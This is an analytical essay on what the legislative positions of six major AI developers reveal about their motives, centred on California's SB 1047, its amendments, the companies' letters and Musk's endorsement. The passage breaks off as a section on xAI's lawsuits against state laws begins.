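# What AI developers' positions on legislation reveal about their motives

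## The companies, the two kinds of law and the three explanations

Six American companies dominate the argument over how the United States should regulate advanced artificial intelligence: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which Elon Musk founded and which is now part of his company SpaceX. Since 2024 they have taken different sides on the same bills. Musk endorsed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Anthropic endorsed the state's SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Meta mostly opposed the stricter proposals or tried to narrow them, though some of their positions shifted in 2026. Microsoft proposed a deepfake fraud statute, which addressed a different problem from those bills.

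Observers have offered three broad explanations for the split. A company may resist laws that interfere with what it sells, back laws that hurt its competitors, or act on what its leaders believe about the danger. Testing these explanations fairly requires knowing what kind of law was proposed, how each company earns its money, and what each explanation would have predicted beforehand.

### Frontier rules and narrow harm laws

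A frontier rule puts duties on the developers of the most capable AI models because of severe or catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Developers must meet most of these duties before release, for example by testing the model or publishing a safety framework, in which they describe how they assess and limit severe risks. Some duties, such as incident reporting, continue after release.

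Frontier rules vary widely in strength. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examined bills on the most advanced models in three states and found largely similar requirements for transparency and whistleblower protection, without new liability for harm. Anthropic has since argued that transparency alone is insufficient and that governments should ultimately be able to "slow or block" the deployment of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A company could sincerely want transparency rules and still dread giving governments that power.

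A narrow harm law targets a specific misuse or injury. It usually binds the person who commits the act and applies after the harm. Much of what the states have passed looks like this. Forty-one states passed 107 laws directly about AI in 2024, according to a count by the NYU Center on Tech Policy that Fu and Phillips-Robins cite. Twenty-two states barred the use of AI to make child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery. Seventeen restricted AI in political advertising or required its disclosure, and three limited the use of a person's likeness or voice.

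The distinction matters for judging motives because the two kinds of law burden different people. If a legislature raises the penalty for fraud with a cloned voice, the fraudster faces prosecution and the developer can go on selling the same model. A developer gives up little by supporting such a law, so its support can't be compared directly with another company's opposition to a frontier rule. There are exceptions, such as a law against sexual deepfakes that also requires social networks to take the images down. That requirement burdens Meta and xAI, which run social networks, but not Anthropic.

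Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, fits neither category. It put duties on developers and users of systems that help make "consequential" decisions in areas such as housing, employment and health care, including paperwork and assessments of the risk of bias. The duties began before anyone used the system, as under a frontier rule, but the law targeted ordinary discrimination and reached well beyond the most capable models. Fu and Phillips-Robins contrast this with the older pattern, in which courts impose liability after discrimination has happened, mainly on the employer or landlord, and a software supplier is harder to sue. Colorado made the duty apply earlier and moved part of it from the user to the supplier. Either change alone can lead a developer to fight a law it would otherwise ignore.

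### Preemption

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same matter. It is based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution. In the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019), Jay Sykes and Nicole Vanatko describe two forms, express and implied. Congress can preempt state law expressly by saying so in a statute. Courts can find preemption implied, either because federal regulation occupies the whole field or because the state law conflicts with the federal one. A conflict exists if nobody could obey both laws, or if the state law obstructs a federal purpose, for example by going beyond a limit that Congress meant as a "ceiling".

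Unlike a ceiling, floor preemption removes weaker state rules and leaves stricter ones in force. So we can't infer much from a company's statement that it "supports preemption" until we know what the federal law would contain and whether states could exceed it. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, Congress has typically supplied a federal rule when it displaced state ones. The original version of the AI moratorium that the Senate defeated in July 2025 would instead have stopped states from enforcing or passing most AI laws for a fixed period, without a federal replacement.

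Congress can also aim preemption at one kind of law. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described a bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan that would override state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years. State laws of general application and state rules on the deployment and use of AI products would remain in force. A company could back that bill and truthfully say that states could still punish deepfake fraud, even though the bill would mainly override state frontier rules.

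### What the six companies sell

The table gives the commercial facts that are relevant to most of the later cases. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or alter it. If a model is closed, the developer keeps the parameters private and sells access or gives it away.

| Company | Main source of revenue | Open or closed models | Other products that AI law touches |
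|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Usage-based sales of its Claude models | Closed | Few beyond Claude and the tools built on it |
| OpenAI | Business customers, who overtook consumers in 2026 | Mostly closed, some open-weight | ChatGPT as a mass consumer product; advertising |
| Google | Advertising | Closed Gemini models, open-weight Gemma models | Search, YouTube, Android, cloud services |
| Meta | Advertising | Mixed; its Llama models are open-weight | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp |
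| Microsoft | Software and cloud services | Mixed; its Phi models are open-weight | Windows, Office, LinkedIn, cloud services |
| xAI (part of SpaceX) | Renting out data-centre capacity | Mostly closed; some older Grok models are open-weight | The social network X; the Grok chatbot |

Anthropic comes closest to selling only models. Of its nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 revenue, about $3.8 billion came from customers who paid by usage and $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). A rule that delayed a Claude release would affect nearly everything it sells. Google, at the other extreme, sells more than $80 billion of advertising each quarter, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win After Buzzkill Cutbacks*. For a company of that size, the paperwork under a transparency rule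 is presumably trivial, so any serious objection would have to concern delay, legal exposure or rules that might follow.

OpenAI's revenue has shifted towards businesses. The Daily Upside, citing finance chief Sarah Friar, put the split early in 2026 at about 60% from consumers and 40% from businesses. By August, according to a brief Chinese-language bulletin, 网通社's *OpenAI企业业务收入超预期 成为主要收入来源* (2026), she was saying that business revenue had passed consumer revenue. A shift like this is useful for studying motives because it changes the company's commercial interest while many of the people and much of the technology stay the same.

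xAI is the odd one out. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) puts most of SpaceX's AI income down to renting computing capacity to other developers, Anthropic and Google among them, rather than to its own models. Anthropic alone agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on that capacity over terms extending into 2029, a figure that appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. A frontier rule that slowed Anthropic down could therefore help Grok as a product and hurt SpaceX as a landlord.

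### Three explanations and what each predicts

On the business-model explanation, a company accepts rules that leave its products and revenue alone and resists those that don't. This should hold for the details of a bill as well as its general aim. For example, a developer that publishes its weights should object to a duty to control a model after release, since nobody can recall a file that strangers have already copied, while a company that sells closed models through its own servers should find the same duty tolerable. The explanation also predicts that a company that wants to look responsible will pick the lightest bill available. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) makes roughly this charge against Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 after objecting to the stricter SB 1047. Evidence against the explanation would be a company backing a rule that costs its main product significant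 money, or spending effort to fight a rule that would hardly affect it.

According to the market-position explanation, a company backs rules that hurt its rivals more than itself, because it may gain an advantage even if it has to pay to comply. A fixed compliance cost is a nuisance to a company with billions in revenue but a serious burden to a start-up. A duty to publish a safety framework adds little expense for a developer that already publishes one. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means bending public rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

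Anthropic has denied any such aim. When it announced a donation to Public First Action, a political group, it wrote that its preferred policies would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less", and that transparency rules should cover only the developers of the most powerful models. Exempting other developers deals with the worry about start-ups, but does less about rivals of Anthropic's own size, which might have to build procedures that Anthropic already has.

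The market-position explanation predicts that a company will support laws that burden its rivals more than itself and oppose laws that do the reverse. An endorsement of a rule that exempts the company's closest competitors would count against this explanation. The test is hard to apply because the companies depend on one another, so a law that harms Google doesn't clearly benefit Anthropic. Reuters found that Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, while also investing in it, supplying its computing power and competing with it.

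According to the risk-belief explanation, a company's stance depends on how dangerous its leaders think advanced AI is. If they are worried, the explanation predicts that the company will support frontier rules even when they would hurt the company, and that its stance will stay stable as commercial circumstances change. Leaders who think honestly about risk will still revise their position when models improve or a safety method fails, but a position that changes with the company's revenue is suspicious.

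Belief can also lead to opposition. An executive who thinks catastrophe unlikely and competition with China urgent ought to oppose frontier rules even if compliance were free. Mark Zuckerberg argues roughly this way. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026), which compares company proposals, reports that he rejects pre-release review and warns that delaying a release "even by a month" could cost the United States its lead. That position also suits Meta commercially, so, as with Anthropic, it is hard to tell conviction from convenience.

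The best evidence of sincere belief is a costly signal, an act that would require too great a sacrifice from someone who did not hold the stated view. Warning of possible losses is weaker evidence. In the prospectus for its stock-market listing, published in October 2026, Anthropic warned investors of possible "political backlash" over its safety stance (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). But a company about to sell shares has legal reasons to list every risk it can think of, and a risk of backlash is not yet a loss. The blogger Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought Anthropic had used the same document to play down both the danger and its own willingness to make sacrifices for safety. Albergotti, drawing on years of covering companies, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it". That is informed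 testimony about their character, but it doesn't establish what they would do if they had to give up a lot to act on their beliefs.

### How much an endorsement proves

Two explanations often predict the same act. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Amodei has said businesses want models they can easily control and understand, and that such models are also necessary to avoid disaster. If he is right, a developer that cared only about business customers and one that feared catastrophe would say many of the same things in public.

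A small calculation shows how little an endorsement then proves. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose a company endorses a transparency bill, and suppose for simplicity that either the risk-belief explanation or the market-position explanation is true of it, and not both. If its leaders are acting on fear of catastrophe, the probability that they endorse the bill is 0.8. If they are acting to burden rivals, it is 0.6. Beforehand an observer thinks the two explanations equally likely, which makes the odds 1 to 1. Bayes' rule says to multiply those odds by the ratio of the two probabilities:

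(1 ÷ 1) × (0.8 ÷ 0.6) = 4 ÷ 3

The odds move to 4 to 3 in favour of risk belief. The observer's probability for it has risen from 50% to about 57%, which is little reason to change one's view of a company.

On the same invented numbers, a failure to endorse would have been stronger evidence than an endorsement. Its probability is 0.2 under risk belief and 0.4 under market position, so the odds would have moved to 2 to 1 against risk belief. If a harsher bill would cost the company more than its rivals, the probability of endorsement might be 0.5 under risk belief and 0.1 under market position. An endorsement would then be less likely under either explanation, but it would move the odds to 5 to 1 in favor of risk belief.

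Even three easy endorsements, if they were independent, would bring the odds only to 64 to 27, or about 2.4 to 1. They are rarely independent, since the same strategy may explain all three. Nobody knows the true probabilities for any real company, but the calculation is useful because it requires asking how likely the same act would have been if the other explanation were true. People who feel sure about a company's motives tend to skip that question.

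### Whose motive?

"The company's motive" is a simplification. Executives decide what the company will say, while policy staff negotiate drafts with legislators and may accept a weak bill to keep their influence over the next one. Investors want a return. Researchers may care most about the risk itself, or about whether they can publish. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that worry about catastrophic risk exists "within our organization" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), but it did not say that everyone there shares that worry.

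When people in a company disagree, the views of those with legal control are likely to prevail. In Zvi's reading of the filing, Anthropic's founders jointly hold one special share with 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and Google and Amazon hold shares without votes. The founders' beliefs therefore matter more than they would if outside shareholders could remove the management. Investors still have influence, because Anthropic needs huge sums for computing and has to keep them willing to provide the money.

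Company leaders also act personally. The policy writer Leicht, in *Anthropic Against Itself*, observes that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has put money into a super PAC, an independent political spending group, in a way that leaves the company some "plausible deniability". His donation is therefore weaker evidence about OpenAI than about Brockman himself. Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 is likewise weaker evidence about xAI than about Musk. A trade association's letter is even weaker evidence about a member company, which may disagree with parts of it, and a company's silence doesn't reveal its position.

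A person can also have several motives at once. Leicht thinks Anthropic's distance from the Trump administration is easiest to understand as a commitment on principle, but he adds that it could be a long-term bet on a backlash against the technology industry by 2028. The commentator Liron Shapira, whom Albergotti quotes, grants that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried about AI and says the company benefits from framing safety as a problem. Both statements can be true, and if they are, the calculation above is wrong to assume that it must be one motive or the other. To find out which motive the decision depended on, one would need to know whether Anthropic would have endorsed the same bill if it had feared AI less, or if the bill had cost it more.

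## California's SB 1047 in 2024: OpenAI, Google and Meta against, Anthropic in between

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, in February 2024. The state Senate approved it 32 to 1 in May, and the legislature passed a heavily amended version at the end of August. Each company's letter should be judged against the version of the bill the company was responding to, because amendments could make an objection that was sound in June out of date by September.

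### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Starting in 2027, a state agency could change the computing threshold, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated in June that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of that computing power, so Wiener's bill applied to models that nobody had yet built.

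Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties itself. The original developer still had obligations when the changes were smaller. It had to take reasonable care over "derivatives" of its model, which included unmodified copies, and it had to test what others could do by fine-tuning the model or removing its safeguards.

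The duties all concerned "critical harm". This included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted, but harm based on information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

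Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft, build the capability to shut it down fully, and adopt a written safety and security protocol, the bill's name for a safety framework. It had to publish a redacted version of the protocol and show the attorney general the full text on request. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from January 2026, undergo a yearly compliance audit by an outside auditor. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have had to recall weights they had already published.

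The attorney general could sue for violations. If a violation caused death, injury, theft, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum would be $10 million, then $30 million. The attorney general could also seek damages, or ask a court for an injunction before anyone was harmed.

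### What the August amendments removed

Under the June version of the bill, a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, accredited their auditors and charged fees. Developers would have had to give "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state could have fined them up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and the committee's summary lists no requirement that a violation cause harm. Developers and cloud companies would also have had to publish uniform price lists, which have no obvious connection to preventing catastrophes.

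In August the legislature dropped the division and the price lists and tied fines to actual harm or an imminent threat. It removed perjury charges for developers who lied about their testing and added the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. It replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", which Zvi's *Guide to SB 1047* describes as the default standard in common law. Under that standard, a developer that tested carefully and still missed a danger would have had a defence.

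Other changes since June kept or strengthened oversight. The final version moved the start of audits from 2028 to 2026. It also gave the Government Operations Agency, an existing state body, part of the abolished division's work, including the power to issue binding rules for auditors.

Opponents did not always adjust their arguments to the bill's new text. On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its co-signatories asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill, complaining that it required "unrealistic guarantees". By then the standard was reasonable care, which does not require a guarantee. Their complaint about "know your customer" rules was more accurate, since the final bill still required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who rented enough capacity to train a covered model.

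### Meta's objection on open models

Meta wrote to Wiener in June, before these changes. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, as objecting to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". A newsletter from the same month, *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024), summarizes his main argument that developers would be liable for scenarios they weren't equipped to prevent, and that this risk would discourage them from releasing models openly. Meta had a clear commercial interest in this argument because its Llama models were open-weight.

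It also had a point, as the Assembly committee, which supported the bill, raised much the same problem using rough figures for GPT-4. Leaked and possibly unreliable specifications put that model's training data at 13 trillion tokens, or small chunks of text. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at about 200,000 tokens. By these figures, the original training data was 65 million times as large. Yet the June text left the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that used up to nearly a third of the original computing power. The committee doubted that anyone could ensure a model's safety across so wide a range.

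The August amendments only partly met this concern. Reasonable care is a more forgiving standard, but Meta still had no way to police copies of its published weights. It also could not have passed the risk on through Llama's licence, because the final bill voided contract terms that shifted liability to users. The bill would therefore have been harder on Meta than on its rivals with closed models.

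Sherman's complaint about missing standards is less convincing. The committee thought the required risk assessments broadly matched national and international guidelines and procedures developers already claimed to follow. Anthropic agreed with Meta that the field had no settled best practices, but took this as a reason to rewrite the bill. Meta showed less interest in amending it. In August its California policy lead, Kevin McKinley, called SB 1047 "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times (2024).

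### Google's complaint and Microsoft's unknown position

Google's stated reason for opposing the bill was the business climate. In a letter quoted in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Google predicted that California would become "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Its prediction doesn't identify which of the bill's duties would drive companies away. A Reuters report carried by ThePrint attributes a similar line to Meta.

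The cost of writing a safety protocol probably doesn't explain Google's opposition, because Google already had a similar framework. The duties on cloud operators are a more likely reason. Google rents out large computing clusters, so the bill would have applied to it both as a developer and as a cloud provider that had to vet its customers. But no quoted part of its letter mentions those duties, so this is a guess.

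Microsoft shouldn't be counted on either side, because no primary document establishes whether it opposed SB 1047, wanted amendments or merely commented. The Markup reports that Microsoft sent lawmakers a lengthy letter, and discusses it in a passage about technology companies' opposition, but doesn't quote it. PYMNTS, drawing on Reuters, lists Google, OpenAI and Meta as the companies that raised concerns by letter, and mentions Microsoft only as OpenAI's backer. Defenders of open-source software spoke against the bill at a town hall with Wiener at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, but they weren't speaking for Microsoft.

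### What Anthropic asked for in July

On July 23 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. The company did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to support it if the legislature made all the amendments Anthropic proposed. It did not commit to a position if the legislature made only some of them.

Anthropic's main request was to replace "pre-harm enforcement" with deterrence. The July text allowed the state to sue a developer for an inadequate protocol before any harm occurred. Anthropic wanted each developer to decide what its own protocol contained. Under its proposal, the state could act before any harm only if a developer failed to adopt, publish or follow a protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If a substandard protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would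 share liability even if someone else had misused the model.

Anthropic defended this position from its own experience. Its leaders had spent months drafting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. If the company that wrote the industry's first such policy was still learning how to use it, a new state agency could easily impose the wrong rules. In its letter, Anthropic nonetheless argued that developers should share liability, because a developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help a terrorist plan an attack, while a laptop manufacturer can't stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan one.

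Anthropic was not only asking for lighter treatment, because it also volunteered to be liable for some harms that its customers might cause. Still, its proposal would have exchanged regular costs for a large cost in a rare event, which a company that thought catastrophe very unlikely would gladly accept. Liability also deters less when the damage exceeds everything the company owns, as it might after an attack with mass casualties. The Assembly committee had already quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late. That warning is awkward for Anthropic, which wrote in its own letter that models would probably be capable of catastrophic harm in the near future.

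The table compares its main requests with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request in July | Final bill | Effect on Anthropic's own burden |
|---|---|---|
| Limit enforcement before harm | Partly: fines limited, injunctions still available | Lower |
| Let developers decide what their protocols contain | Mostly no: the bill listed what a protocol had to cover | Lower |
| Count a protocol's quality when judging reasonable care | Yes | Higher if its protocol was weak, lower if it was strong |
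| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Yes, but another agency took over some powers | Lower |
| Drop uniform pricing | Yes | Lower, since it sells access to its models |
| Drop customer checks for cloud computing | No | Little direct effect; the duty fell on cloud operators |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | No | Lower |
| Narrow whistleblower protection and exclude contractors | No | Lower |

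Most of the requests would have made things easier for Anthropic. That alone doesn't show bad faith, since someone who cared only about preventing disasters would also want to remove useless costs, such as those of the uniform pricing requirement. The whistleblower request is harder to defend on those grounds. Anthropic wanted to protect only employees who reported that the company had made false statements or breached its protocol, and warned that broader wording would invite spurious reports that leaked trade secrets. But the protocol itself might be inadequate. The final bill protected employees who reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk, even if their employer had broken no law. A company worried about catastrophe should want to hear from those employees most.

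### Was the August letter an endorsement?

On August 21 Amodei wrote to Newsom on Anthropic's behalf. The amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version his company had proposed. Anthropic (2024) now believed that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but was "not certain of this". It expected companies like itself to be able to manage the compliance burden. It still worried, among other things, that the bill allowed injunctions before any harm had occurred and that auditors, who had to judge "reasonable care", might stray from the core safety questions.

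Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) treated Amodei's letter to Governor Newsom as support for the bill, but the letter was more careful than the headline. Amodei assessed the bill favourably without using the word "endorse" or asking Newsom to sign it. He set out the pros and cons to inform the governor's decision, and gave advice that would apply whether or not the bill became law.

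The letter still carried some weight. By August 21 Anthropic had most of the concessions it was likely to get, and it could have stayed silent. A favourable letter could only raise the chance that the bill would become law and bind the company. In the letter, a developer the bill would cover also told Newsom that compliance was workable, which undercut warnings from the rest of the industry.

Fear of catastrophe would explain that choice, but so would less flattering motives. According to the letter, some companies had no safety framework, unlike Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so the bill would have given those companies more new work. Hedged approval also let Anthropic stay on good terms with the bill's supporters without fully breaking with the other developers. Endorsing the bill outright would have been stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe, because it would have put more strain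 on Anthropic's relations with those developers.

### OpenAI's case for leaving it to Washington

On the same day, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, sent Wiener a letter opposing the bill. OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because federal agencies have the expertise. It also warned that states competing for the few qualified people would leave everyone weaker, that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation, and that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California.

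Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because although Kwon mentioned the safety protocols and the enforcement powers, his complaint was that a state would hold those powers. Kwon didn't argue that 72 hours was too short or that the audits were badly designed.

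Kwon's claim that people would leave California was weak. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner's reading of the July text, the bill applied to companies that trained covered models in California or provided them there, so a developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply if it wanted Californian customers. Wiener also recalled that technology companies had predicted an exodus over the state's 2018 privacy law, and it never came. Kwon relied on criticism from members of Congress, including a letter Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote before the August amendments. According to a later letter that the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published, the amendments had improved the bill, but its basic design still had "substantial problems".

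The argument about federal expertise is stronger. Biological weapons are a national problem, and Anthropic agreed that in theory the federal government might handle such risks best. It thought California could draw on federal expertise by using guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and the bill required developers to consider that guidance. The bill also did not apply where federal law preempted it.

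If OpenAI objected only to a state imposing these duties, it should have been willing to accept them in a federal statute. In his letter, Kwon named three federal bills that OpenAI supported. He said the Future of AI Innovation Act would give congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, the CREATE AI Act would widen access to research resources, and the National Science Foundation AI Education Act would train workers. He did not describe any of them as requiring OpenAI to test a model, submit to an audit or hold back a dangerous release. The other federal measures he praised were an executive order and voluntary commitments.

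In OpenAI's defense, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that a federal agency should license the most capable models, which would have gone further than SB 1047 in some respects. OpenAI also couldn't endorse an equivalent federal bill if nobody had written one. But Kwon could have listed the duties in SB 1047 that OpenAI wanted Congress to enact, and he didn't. Google and Meta didn't endorse a federal bill with comparable duties in the reported parts of their letters either.

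Congress had passed no such law, and Wiener said he had no confidence that it would. Anthropic expected serious misuse to become possible in as little as one to three years and doubted that Congress would act soon enough. A company that shared that timetable and still preferred to wait for a federal law owed the public an explanation of what would protect people in the meantime. Kwon pointed to existing federal policy, most of which was voluntary for the companies.

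He did accept that states have a role in dealing with deepfakes and bias in hiring. That fits his principle, because neither is mainly a matter of national security. It also fits the business-model explanation.

### The veto

By September, Newsom had heard from the companies and their trade groups, from Musk, who had endorsed the bill, and from a group of current and former employees of AI laboratories, who had asked him to sign it. He vetoed it on September 29, 2024.

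In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security while smaller, specialised models became just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would hold large models to strict standards even for basic tasks, regardless of where they were used or whether they made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

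The first of these objections conflicts with much of the industry's case. Opponents had warned that SB 1047 would crush start-ups, and Wiener replied by pointing to the $100 million threshold. A law that applied to any dangerous model, as Newsom seemed to want, might have covered many more small companies. Newsom's second objection is also questionable. A model that can help design a weapon is dangerous whether it runs in a hospital or on a student's laptop, so the setting is a poor guide to the harms the bill covered.

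Newsom did not accept OpenAI's argument that regulating frontier models should be left to the federal government. He wrote that California had a role even where national security was involved, and that it might need to act alone if Congress did not act. He also rejected waiting for a catastrophe before acting. He wanted a rule based more firmly on evidence about what AI systems can do, and he asked a group of academics to help the state develop one. The group included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047.

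## Elon Musk's endorsement of SB 1047 and xAI's later conduct

Elon Musk endorsed SB 1047 on August 26, 2024, five days after OpenAI asked Wiener to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government and two days before the Assembly voted. "This is a tough call and will make some people upset," he wrote on X, but California should "probably" pass the bill. Fox Business' *Elon Musk endorses California AI regulation bill* also quotes him as saying that he had advocated AI regulation for "over 20 years", just as society regulates any other technology that might endanger the public. He didn't say which of the bill's duties he favoured or why the call was tough.

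Musk was right that some people would be upset. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen opposed the bill (Fortune, 2024), and his firm had invested in xAI three months earlier. Annoying one of several investors is a small sacrifice for someone as rich as Musk, but the other companies' letters on SB 1047 mostly pleased their investors.

### Whether the bill would have covered xAI

An endorsement means more if the law would bind the person giving it. Musk had said that summer that he would move companies out of California, but *Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California’s AI bill* (2024) pointed out that the bill would still apply to xAI.

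xAI was also large enough to reach the bill's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. In July 2024 Musk said that xAI had started training in Memphis on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each chip can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision developers commonly use for training. If xAI got 40% of that in practice, which is an assumption, the whole cluster would manage:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second

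At that rate, a training run would pass 10^26 operations after 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. By then it would have used about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at an assumed market price of $2 an hour. The run would have taken longer with fewer working chips, but xAI couldn't expect to stay below the thresholds for long while the law applied to OpenAI.

### The case that he meant it

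Musk called for AI regulation for years before he founded xAI. At MIT in October 2014, he said that AI probably needed some oversight at the national and perhaps the international level. In July 2017, he told a meeting of US governors that AI was a rare case in which governments should regulate in advance, because by the time they reacted it would be too late. In February 2020, he wrote that every organisation developing advanced AI should be regulated, including his own company, Tesla.

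These statements support only about ten years of advocacy, not the "over 20" Musk claimed, but they are still good evidence of a settled opinion. The 2020 remark is the most useful because he said one of his own companies should be regulated. His 2017 remark was about what became the main dispute over SB 1047, whether a state should act before or after a catastrophe.

His signature on the 2023 pause letter is weaker evidence than it appears. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Grech (2026), in *Dario Is Right*, counts Musk among the signatories. But Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, although he didn't announce the company until July. The pause would not have held xAI back,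 because it had no model yet, and would have given it time to catch up. Musk's signature is therefore consistent with either fear of advanced AI or a plan to compete with OpenAI.

Musk has continued to describe the danger in strong terms. Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?* reports that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at 10% to 20%, and that he testified in 2026 to fearing a "Terminator outcome". He gave that testimony in his own lawsuit against OpenAI, where presenting the company as reckless helped his case. The estimate is harder to attribute to legal strategy. It is also an awkward belief for the head of an AI company, and it doesn't seem to have stopped him from building larger models.

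### The case that he wanted to hurt OpenAI

Musk co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018, and has feuded publicly with Altman for years. He sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024 over the company's departure from its non-profit aim, and he filed a new version of the suit three weeks before his post about SB 1047. (He lost in May 2026.) OpenAI had publicly opposed the bill by August 26, so endorsing it let Musk appear more responsible than the people he was suing.

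Musk could also have gained commercially from the bill. xAI was a late entrant, and a law that slowed every developer's releases would most hurt those with the most advanced models and the most customers. If OpenAI had to delay a release for more testing, xAI would have more time to catch up.

The details of the bill count against the market-position explanation, though, because SB 1047 would probably have burdened xAI at least as much as its rivals. The bill's thresholds depended on the size of a training run, not on market share, so with the Memphis cluster xAI would have come under the law at about the same time as the leaders. It would also have had more to do than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, because it didn't publish even a draft safety framework until February 2025, and it had much less revenue than OpenAI to pay for the work.

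That objection doesn't rule out a personal grudge, since a man may accept a burden on his own company for the pleasure of embarrassing an enemy. But a grudge is a different motive from seeking market advantage, and it is little help in predicting what xAI would do when OpenAI wasn't involved.

### xAI and the later frontier rules

The fairest test of the endorsement would be xAI's stance on later frontier rules, above all California's SB 53 in 2025, but the evidence here is too thin to determine that stance. MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) reports that when SpaceX filed to go public in May 2026, it named two frontier rules, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, among the regulatory risks to xAI. This is a legal disclosure, like the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, and doesn't establish a position on either law.

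xAI signed only the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. That choice is consistent with accepting duties about catastrophic risk while refusing duties about transparency and copyright, and its lawsuits in the United States show the same division.

### Three lawsuits against state laws

Between December 2025 and July 2026 xAI sued three states over AI laws, none of them a frontier rule.

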